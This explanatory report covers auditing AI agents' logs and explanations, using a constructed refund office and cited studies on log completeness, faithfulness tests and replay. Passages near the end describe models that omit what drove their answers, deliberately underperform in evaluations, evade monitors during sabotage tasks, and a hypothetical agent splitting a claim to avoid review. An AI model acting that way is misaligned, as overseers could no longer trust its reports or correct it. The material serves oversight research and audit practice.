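Financial auditors have long treated completeness as a separate question. Zhao notes that they test it by starting from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing each item into the company's books.

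### Sixteen frameworks with a single writer

Agents often have no such outside source. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness, the software that calls tools for a model and also logs what happened. None of the sixteen agent frameworks it examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log.

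A language model made these judgements from the source code, quoting the file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but not this question, so the finding rests on the two models.

The team then tested whether a hash chain can detect falsification by the program that writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected none of the falsifications.

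Harnesses also lose log entries when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It also leaves both out of the log when it rejects a call's argument. An unmodified SWE-agent lost calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The entries that remain in such a log are accurate, and a reader can't tell from the log that others are missing.

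SWE-agent rejected these replies, so its logs omitted attempts but not effects. An auditor might still want to know about attempts, for example if a refund agent tried to pay three strangers before it settled on one. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an outside record and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Why careful reading is not enough

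Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice when something is wrong with a log. They took 115 logs from five coding harnesses and made one change to a copy of each, either removing an entry, rewriting one, or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of people then judged each version separately.

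| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because if one log in a hundred were altered, about 98 percent of the logs it flagged would be unaltered.

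Omissions are the main concern for the refund office, but in a separate test on the aider logs, neither model could tell a log with a missing reply from a complete one. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs. Both did better with invented sentences, which gave them something to doubt. Sonnet flagged all 14 logs that contained one, and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

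In 74 to 91 percent of runs, the models used the log to correctly name the software fault that the agent had worked on. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model labelled the passages it cited as either the agent's own words or corroboration of them. The share labelled as corroboration was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check found. An office that uses a model to read its logs may therefore get a correct account of an incident, but it shouldn't rely on the model's assurance that the account is well supported.

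### A second writer outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a ledger that the harness doesn't control. Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so a separate process recorded every request and reply, every program started, and every file changed. Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. It treated events missing from the log as omissions, and log entries with no match in the ledger as inventions or rewrites. The rules for each log format exempt text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

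The strongest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and the team fixed every rule before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all for calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the team also compared unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every log.

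The comparison reported 109 alterations on 115 held-out logs in five formats. The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence, because the team read these logs and then added exemptions. The program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs with the exemptions the team had named beforehand, and 1 with the added exemptions. An office that sets up such a comparison should expect to make similar adjustments, and should then measure false alarms on logs that nobody used to make them.

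A model that knew the rules also tried to get invented entries past the comparison. In 100 attempts over two rounds, the original rules caught all 65 entries with newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log, because they checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version that lets each ledger item match only once caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, while the original rules flagged none of them.

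The choice of what to record also mattered. In 14 further runs, a program changed any failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the log. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false results. The ledger of programs recorded how each test actually ended, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. It raised no alarm in 14 control runs. A second record of what the refund agents were told would have the same weakness as the ledger of model traffic, so a record of money leaving the account is better.

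Giving the model readers the ledger made little difference to how often they named the fault. The team didn't ask them to use it to look for alterations, so the good results come from the mechanical comparison, not from the models reading with more information.

The study covers five coding harnesses, one operator and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so its percentages may not apply to an office that makes payments. The ledger doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes, and it can't confirm the content of a run's last tool output if the harness never sends that output back to the model. An operator who controls the ledger could also rewrite it, so without an outside copy, the ledger is only a check on the operator's consistency. For one model provider, the team retrieved the provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

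### Comparing both ways at the refund office

The constructed refund office already has a second writer, because the bank keeps its own list of payments. An auditor can use it as follows:

1. Fix the period and the meaning of a match before reading either record. Here, a payment matches a log entry if the order number, payee and amount all agree. The office also needs a rule for orders that the agents place on 31 May and the bank pays on 1 June.
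2. Get the list directly from the bank, and verify the log's hash chain against the latest hash that internal audit holds.
3. For each payment on the bank's list, find the entry in the log. Cross off each entry once it has matched, so that it can't account for two payments.
4. For each entry in the log, find the payment on the bank's list.
5. Investigate whatever is left over on either side.
6. Test the comparison by deleting a few entries from a copy of the log and inventing a few others. All of them should turn up. A comparison of the May log with April's bank list should find almost no matches.

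For May, the constructed figures are 10,000 payments on the bank's list and 9,988 entries in the log:

| On the bank's list | In the agents' log | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9,985 |
| Yes | No | 15 |
| No | Yes | 3 |

Comparing the totals would have been misleading because the missing and surplus entries partly cancel out. The totals differ by 12, although there are 18 discrepancies. If the log had contained 15 surplus entries, as many as were missing, the totals would have been equal.

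The 15 payments missing from the log are also the 15 that have no grant. An auditor who started from the log would have found the 45 payments whose payee or amount fell outside their grants, but would have missed every payment that nobody had authorised. If the office had avoided those 45 mistakes, an auditor using only the log could have found nothing wrong that month.

This overlap is to be expected, because a payment that bypasses the checkpoint can easily bypass the logging software too. The missing entries are therefore not a random sample of the office's payments, and an auditor can't assume that they resemble the remaining entries.

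The three entries without a payment need a different explanation. Zhao's proofs don't cover them, because the proofs assume that an operator never invents an entry. The bank may have rejected the orders, or the agents may have logged one order twice. Someone may also have invented an entry to make an unpaid claim look settled. These entries don't contradict the claim about authorisation, which concerns only payments that happened. But a resident may still be waiting for money that the log shows as paid. If the checkpoint has already counted that payment towards her grant's maximum, it may block a second attempt to pay her.

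The result is only as complete as the bank's list, which covers one account and leaves out refused claims. To check refused claims, the auditor has to compare the log with the city's web portal in the same way.

### Measuring what a log holds

A log can include an event and still omit the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues define separate measures for missing events and missing details. An action is relevant if a rule could depend on it.

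**Action coverage** is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record:

coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions.

**Record fidelity** is the average, over the actions that left a trace, of

required fields that the record preserves / all required fields.

**Policy decidability** is the share of rules that the record can settle, whether the answer is that the system complied or that it didn't:

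decidability = rules that the record can settle / all rules.

In the constructed office, coverage for May is 9,985 out of 10,000, or 99.85 percent. Suppose each entry should hold the order number, payee, amount, grant number and time of payment, but the log omits the time. Fidelity is then 80 percent. Suppose also that the office has four rules: the grant must name the payee, the total must stay within the maximum, the official must approve the grant before the payment, and the grant must still be in force at the time of payment. Without that time, the auditor can't check the last two rules, even with a complete register of grants, so decidability is 50 percent.

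Nian and colleagues proved that one missing field can leave a rule undecidable. If the record lacks the time of payment, for example, even a million more entries without it wouldn't help, but the bank's list would, because it gives the time.

Measuring coverage requires a count of actions from outside the log, because a log compared only with itself would always show 100 percent coverage. The log in this example covers 99.85 percent of actions, but the missing 0.15 percent are all breaches. Nian and colleagues leave the acceptable level to each deployment and offer no method for setting it. For a promise about every payment, anything below full coverage could leave a breach unrecorded.

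Nian and colleagues also measure whether a record shows the stages that led to an action. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the content and tries again. A person approves the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent reworded it to get around the policy. The measure can miss gaps in the record, because an unrecorded stage can look like one that never happened. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each stage may be needed.

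Good records don't have to slow an agent down much. Some members of the same team built Aegis, a checkpoint that checks tool calls and produces signed, hash-chained records as it works. In a test of 1,000 calls, checking a call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. At the median, checking 10,000 constructed payments in a month would add about 83 seconds of waiting. These delays are for a checkpoint that keeps its own record, and don't include a second record by an independent writer.

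### Logs that are complete by design

Some designers promise complete records without comparing them with anything else. In Tallam's architecture, a component called the reasoning plane judges each action an agent proposes and writes one record of the decision. Four other components, which control the network, identities, devices and data, carry out the decision and add what they did to the record. Tallam concludes that the records are "complete by construction", so completeness no longer depends on each developer remembering to write a log entry.

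This improves on scattered logs that each hold part of a decision, but the record is complete only for decisions that the reasoning plane made. If the refund office's reissue program sends an order straight to the bank, the reasoning plane makes no decision, so nothing is recorded. Tallam also assumes that the reasoning plane is trustworthy. Dai and colleagues' experiment with aider shows what can happen when the component that writes the record is itself at fault.

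Tallam does plan for missing records. Each record carries identifiers that link it to related records, so an auditor can see when one is missing. In 1,000 simulated workflows, a program reconstructed what had happened from only some of the records, and it never ruled out an action that had taken place. But the simulations began with a full set of records and then withheld some, whereas a payment that never produced a record wouldn't have another record pointing to it. The tests also used a model of the agent and the four other components, so they show that the design works under its own assumptions but provide no evidence about a deployed system.

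The log in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) is deliberately narrower. Faramesh is a checkpoint that permits, defers or denies each action. Its log holds only these decisions, each with a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant system state, and the time. It leaves out tool calls, their execution and their effects. Fatmi states that the log doesn't show whether other systems complied with a decision.

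Decisions are worth keeping in a separate log because a list of payments can't show whether a policy permitted a payment, a person approved it after a delay, no policy applied, or the checkpoint failed. The decision log can distinguish the first two cases. But if the refund office had only that log, it would know that the checkpoint had permitted a $180 refund, not whether the bank had paid $180, $1,800 or nothing.

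Fatmi's tests show why a second record is useful. The program that carried out the actions also counted those it executed without valid permission. In normal operation, 99.93 percent of attempts were free of this fault, and Fatmi attributes the remainder to errors and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. This figure couldn't have come from the decision log, which doesn't record executions.

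The refund office can therefore compare a decision log with the payments made. A payment without a permitted order in the log means that something bypassed the checkpoint or that the log lost an entry. If a permitted order has no matching payment, it may have failed at the bank.

### What the law requires and what a second record exposes

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, developers must build a high-risk system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime. This duty takes effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, from December 2027 at the earliest. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log that only the harness writes could therefore meet this requirement even if the auditor can't tell whether it is complete.

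Technical standards may eventually address completeness, but they aren't finished. The AIMS draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which protects their integrity but doesn't ensure that every action is recorded. According to Zhao, two standards on AI logging, one international and one European, were still going through approval in September 2026. Zhao proposes that future guidance require operators to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

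A second record can reduce privacy by putting the same personal information in another place. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used had to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, so it was effectively another copy of everything. They stored repeated versions of some files, which made it 2.78 times the size of the logs. A similar ledger for the refund agents would contain residents' receipts, account details and explanations of why they needed the money.

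Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the requirement in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations limit themselves to the personal data they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit. Zhao advises keeping in the second record only the fields that the decision rule requires, and limiting who can see them and for how long. For the grant rule, the auditor needs order numbers, payees, amounts and times from the bank, but not receipts.

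Deleting old data is also a problem, because removing entries from a hash chain breaks it. Tallam says that an operator must either keep enough cryptographic proof to verify the rest or accept a date before which nobody can check the whole set. Redaction can likewise make a rule impossible to check. If the city removes payees' names after a year and keeps no other way of matching them, nobody can check whether those payments went to the people named in the grants.

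## Testing whether explanations are true

A log that records a reason for every decision can still contain false reasons. Testers have to rerun the agents under changed conditions to find out whether the constructed refund office's statements give the facts and the rule that produced its decisions.

### Four meanings of "explained"

Suppose an agent in the constructed office refuses a claim and writes that the resident filed it on 12 May, after her deadline of 1 May. Someone who calls this decision "explained" could mean any of four things:

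- An explanation exists. The log holds a statement for this refusal.
- The explanation agrees with the record. The city's web portal shows that the claim arrived on 12 May, and the rules did set the deadline at 1 May.
- The explanation is faithful. The agent refused because the claim was late.
- The resident can use the explanation to contest the decision. She can see that the date counted against her, and send proof that she filed earlier.

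An explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a claim was late, but the agent refused it because it couldn't read the receipt. If the agent says it refused the claim for being late, that statement agrees with the record but is unfaithful. The statement "the eligibility score was below 0.6" might be faithful, but the resident couldn't act on it.

### Why an action was allowed and why the AI chose it

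The office can explain exactly why the checkpoint allowed a payment, because an auditor can repeat the checkpoint's steps and get the same answer.

That explains the permission, but not the agent's choice. Suppose two residents each paid twice for a parking permit, and an official approved a grant for both. The agent pays one and refuses the other. The checkpoint's log shows why the payment was allowed, but it contains nothing about the refusal because the agent never ordered a second payment. The log therefore can't show why the agent treated the two claims differently, and an office doesn't explain the difference by answering that the grant covered the payment.

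There is no such gap if a program also makes the choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program and the program computes the answer, so the program's steps are faithful by construction. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. For example, a filing deadline is easy to translate, unlike a judgment about whether a blurred receipt is convincing.

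For decisions that the agents make themselves, the office has five tests:

1. Check that a statement is present.
2. Check that it agrees with the record.
3. Change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes.
4. Change something that the statement doesn't mention and see whether the decision changes.
5. Replay the original decision.

### Checking the text first

A program checks presence by comparing the log with the portal's list of decisions. However, Brandes found that such a check can pass a statement that contains nothing useful.

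Checking agreement takes a little more work because the auditor must compare each stated fact with its source, such as the filing date with the portal's time stamp, and confirm that the cited rule exists in version 4 and applies to those facts. This catches an agent that misread a date or invented a rule. The auditor can't check any fact that the log leaves out.

Both tests are practical to run on every decision. But neither can detect an agent that decides for one reason and then records a different, factually true one.

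### Changing the stated reason

In the constructed office, testers take 200 refusals that the agents attributed to late filing. They copy each file and change only the filing date, moving it before the deadline. They give the copies to the same agents in a test system that can't pay anyone or write to residents. If lateness was the reason, the agents should now accept the claims. They accept 150 and still refuse 50.

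For the 150 claims, lateness apparently made the difference, because the agents accepted each claim once it was on time and the rest of the file was unchanged. Other factors may also have mattered. If the agents enforced the deadline only for residents of one district, a late claim from that district would also pass the test, even though its statement doesn't mention the district.

It would be wrong to report the other 50 as false explanations straight away, because there are several ways a refusal can survive the change:

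- The file had a second fault, such as a missing receipt, that was also enough for a refusal.
- The agent refused for some other reason and used the date as a justification.
- The change was incomplete. A letter in the file may still carry the old date, so the agent still treats the claim as late.
- The agent doesn't always give the same answer to the same file.

Until somebody separates these, the verdict on the 50 is undecidable. Inconsistent answers could also have produced some of the 150 acceptances, so the testers need a control. They run the original 200 files again, unchanged, and repeat both versions several times. For a file x and its altered copy x′, the effect of the stated reason is

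effect = P(refusal given x) − P(refusal given x′).

If an agent refuses the late version in all ten runs and the timely version in one of ten, the estimated effect of the date is 0.9. An effect near zero means the date hardly mattered.

Suppose the controls show that the agents are consistent, and suppose 30 of the 50 files also lack a receipt. The testers add a receipt to the timely copies, and the agents accept all 30. The missing receipt was enough for the agents to refuse each claim even when it was on time, so the statement should have mentioned it. A resident who relied on the statement would prove that she filed on time, and the office would refuse her again.

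That leaves 20 files with no leftover dates and no second fault under the rules. In these files, something that the statements don't mention was enough for a refusal. Lateness may still have played a part. To check, the testers can take similar claims that the agents accepted and give them a late date. If the agents then refuse them, lateness can cause a refusal, and the 20 statements may be incomplete rather than invented. The office should count both incomplete and invented statements as failures, since both mislead the resident.

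If the testers drew the 200 at random from a much larger number of late-filing refusals, the share that would still be refused after the change is probably between 19 and 31 percent. This estimate does not cover refusals that the agents explained in other ways, and it does not show that the agents were right to apply the deadline.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests should not be called tests of faithfulness, because they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. That fairly describes the rerun, but this limitation matters less to the refund office than it would to a scientist, because a resident mainly wants to know whether she would have been paid if she had filed on time.

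### Changing something nobody mentioned

In the earlier example, testing the stated reason would not reveal the district's effect on the decision. To detect that effect, testers have to change the district and keep the date the same.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search of this kind, applied to models that decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. The search looks for factors that shift a model's decisions but are largely missing from its explanations, using a 30 percent cutoff for how often the explanations mention a factor. It checks whether a shift is real with McNemar's test, which compares pairs of decisions about the same case.

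In an invented example, testers at the refund office use it on 500 claims, running each claim twice and changing only the resident's district. The agents give the same decision both times for 462 claims, switch from payment to refusal for 30, and switch from refusal to payment for 8. If the district made no difference, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries. Testing more factors makes a striking result by luck more likely, so testers have to set a stricter threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 factors and an overall rate of 5 percent, a factor passes only if its result would occur by chance no more than once in 800 tries, and the district result meets that threshold.

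If the statements never mention the district, they are incomplete for at least some of those claims. But a search covers only the factors it tests, so finding no hidden reasons doesn't show that the agents had none.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers have used the same idea to test models' reasoning text, the steps that a model writes out before its answer, also called its chain of thought. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably moved it. They then check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. The result is

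acknowledgment rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an auditor shouldn't treat a long and careful explanation as a sign of honesty. In another part of the study, models trained to exploit the hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

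Young repeated the hint test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, presumably once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

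Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9 percent of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user and 35.5 percent of those that played on consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model's overall acknowledgment rate can therefore hide factors that it almost never mentions.

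Young also reports that a keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers, but a keyword shows only that the text mentions the hint. The gap is still a good reason for the refund office to keep both the reasoning and the answer, since residents get only the answer.

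The exact percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models, or between the 2025 and 2026 studies, therefore mean little.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them by asking models ordinary questions and looking for contradictions. For example, a model might give the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

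Given these figures, the office can't assume that a statement is true just because an agent wrote it. But the figures aren't estimates for refund agents, which read documents and apply written rules instead of choosing between A, B, C and D, so the office has to measure how often its own agents' statements are true.

### Whether imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a second model the first model's explanation of one decision and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a related case. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. Models also benefited from what seems to be self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks.

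This is consistent with the hint experiments, because an explanation can be a useful guide to how an agent usually decides and still omit the deciding factor in a particular refusal. The office could use such explanations to learn how its agents generally behave, but its promise covers every decision.

Explanations can meet a lower standard when they are used to catch serious faults. Young describes an argument that reasoning text can be useful without matching a model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that overseers worry about. Suppose a refund agent writes that it will split a $2,400 claim into three parts so that no second official sees it. The office can act on that sentence at once, even if the text leaves other things out. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the claim wasn't split, because the agent could split it without writing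 anything down.

Developers rely on reasoning text to monitor their models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this text a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, and that OpenAI has credited such monitoring with helping to reduce misbehaviour in its models.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, showed that monitoring a model through its reasoning is fragile. Its system card, as quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got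 past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This limit may not help the refund office much, since refusing a claim over a date takes little reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

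So the reply holds for text that reveals a fault, but it is now a weaker reason to trust text that doesn't. The office can reasonably have a program search the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it shouldn't use a clean result as evidence that the explanations are faithful. It should also repeat its tests when it changes models.

### Replaying a decision after the model has changed

Rerunning a case with a different date or district tests the agents as they are on the day of the test. If the office replaced its model in June, rerunning May's refusals shows how the June model decides. So the auditor first needs to know whether the system can still reproduce the decisions under investigation.

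In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) shows how this can fail even with a simple model. One experiment used real credit data and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, with no language model. Han fitted one version to 5,808 records and a refreshed version to 7,745, using the same five variables, code and cutoffs. Applicants with an estimated risk of 0.55 or more were denied, those between 0.45 and 0.55 went to a person for review, and the rest were approved.

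The two versions were almost equally accurate on 1,937 applications that neither had seen, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. But they reached different decisions on 23 applications. The original scores of all 23 were within 0.0161 of a cutoff, so an ordinary small change was enough to move them across it. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which turned a denial into a referral.

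Each version gave that applicant the same score in all ten runs. An auditor who had only the new version therefore could not reproduce the denial, however many times they repeated the test. The new version's explanation would accurately describe why it referred the applicant, but it would not explain the original denial.

Han had kept the old version, and it reproduced the denial exactly. Han then used it to test the reasons given for the denial, changing one factor at a time in three separate trials. Each change lowered the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as the stated reasons implied.

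The 23 cases are only 1.2 percent of the total, so replay with a refreshed model would usually have worked. But small errors matter most for applicants near a cutoff, who are probably also among the more likely to complain. The result didn't depend on the particular cutoffs, since at least 14 decisions changed under each of the 39 pairs Han tried.

Language models make replay harder because the office may not control the model. In another of Han's experiments, four successive releases of Claude Opus, spread over 185 days, decided 32 constructed financial cases. The second release gave the same usual verdicts as the first, but agreement then fell to 90.6 percent. Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so an auditor couldn't have predicted which old decisions would change. Claude Opus 5 also rejects requests to set its temperature to zero, which would reduce how much its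 answers vary.

A system can pass a replay test even if its explanations are false. Han ran a small language model on 32 real credit applications at temperature zero, and it reproduced both its decisions and its full records in every repetition. But it had approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had denied. A refund agent that refused every claim and always wrote "late filing" would also replay perfectly. Changing the date on a late claim so that it was on time would expose the false explanation, because the agent would still refuse it and write "late filing".

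Han expresses the value of the retained records as an explanation in a short formula:

E = ω × φ,

where ω is the share of the relevant steps that the records cover and φ is how faithfully they reflect what caused the decision, both between 0 and 1. If φ is zero, complete records still explain nothing. This is a definition, and Han didn't measure E in any of the experiments. It does capture why the office can't make up for unfaithful statements by storing more of them.

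Han wants institutions to keep everything needed to rerun a decision: the model, the exact data its tools returned, its settings, the messages between agents and the policy thresholds. If a provider won't release the model, Han's remaining options are to run a different model locally or delegate less to the AI. An easier but partial remedy is for the refund office to test a random sample of statements within days of the decisions, while the same model is probably still available. That doesn't help a resident who complains a year later about a refusal outside the sample.

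### What European law requires

An office like this one in the European Union could face two legal demands for explanations. One comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

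The reach of Article 86 may be modest. It covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and a parking refund doesn't obviously belong there. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules include the ones that classify these systems as high-risk. It is unclear how anyone could rely on Article 86 before those rules take effect in December 2027. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect in any case, because the General Data Protection Regulation already contains an equivalent one.

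The Court of Justice interpreted that older right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the organisation considers part of the information a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

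A plausible but unfaithful explanation is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. The refund office's testers checked this by changing the filing dates. If a resident was still refused after the change, the office should not tell her that an earlier date would have got her the money.

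The Court requires that the person be able to understand and challenge the decision, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reads Article 86 the same way in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). This is the fourth meaning of "explained", and the office can test it with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which people and AI judges predict a model's behaviour first without its explanations and then with them.

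The office could give volunteers a refused claim and ask whether the agents would accept it if it had a timely date, a receipt, or both. The volunteers would answer once before reading the statement and once after, and the testers would compare both sets of answers with the agents' decisions when the claim is rerun with those changes. If the statement doesn't improve the volunteers' predictions, it is unlikely to help a resident learn what to contest. If it makes them worse, she may use her appeal to prove something that had no effect on the refusal.

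## Estimating how many violations go undetected

The refund office can't tell how many breaches the detector missed from the detector's own list. In the constructed example, the auditor matched May's payments to grants and got a separate list of 60 breaches to compare with the flags. No such list exists for a rule that takes judgment, and May's list can't show how the detector would handle kinds of breach that didn't occur that month. In those cases the office has to estimate. It can plant breaches and count how many the detector finds, examine a random sample of decisions in full, or compare two detectors that work separately.

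### Planting known violations

A seeded violation is a breach that testers plant, so they know in advance that a detector should flag it. In the constructed office, testers write 300 payment records that break the grant rule. Some have no grant, some pay the wrong person, some exceed the maximum and some rely on an expired grant. The testers add these records to a copy of the data the detector reads, so no money moves. The detector's measured miss rate is the share of planted records it fails to flag. Planted breaches can also test whether the report reaches the right person, but that takes a separate drill.

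Testers also have to check that the violations they plant are real. If their program gives an "expired" grant the wrong year, the payment may be valid, in which case the detector is right to ignore it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of detectors for agents' behaviour, lists the fault-injecting program among the components that people might trust without checking. The audit team checked its own program by replay.

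Undetected violations should be estimated separately for each kind of violation. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight fixed rules on planted faults of six kinds. The checker caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two, because no rule checked whether the agent used its tools in the required order or what its reply said. Its overall miss rate would therefore depend entirely on how many faults of each kind the testers planted.

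### What a test with no misses can show

Suppose the detector flags all 300 planted breaches. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses each breach independently with probability m, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for m gives the upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 percent. A detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a miss.

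At the hypothetical rate of 60 real breaches a month, or 720 a year, a miss rate of 1 percent means about seven undetected breaches a year. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the office would have to detect about 3,000 planted breaches without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. The office can publish a measured limit, but no number of trials would bring it to zero, so testing can't show that the detector never misses.

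The bound for each kind of breach is looser. If the testers divide their 300 plants equally among six kinds, they have 50 of each, and even if none of the 50 is missed, the true miss rate for that kind could be as high as about 6 percent. Small tests in published research have the same problem. *AgentGuardian* (2026) reports that its access-control system caught 18 of 20 policy violations, a miss rate of 10 percent. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 32 percent.

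### Examining a random sample in full

Planting breaches tests only for the kinds that somebody thought of. A random sample of real decisions can reveal other kinds, provided that someone examines each decision in full, along with the receipts, the grant and the rules.

If the office examines 300 of its 10,000 constructed decisions and finds no violation, the same formula gives a bound of 1 percent, but this time on the share of all decisions that break a rule. That still allows about 100 violations in the month. The sample provides much less information about the detector than the 300 planted cases did, because those were all violations and nearly all of the sampled decisions will be sound. If the month had 60 violations, the sample would contain none of them about one time in six. To lower the bound to ten violations, the office would have to examine more than a quarter of the month's decisions.

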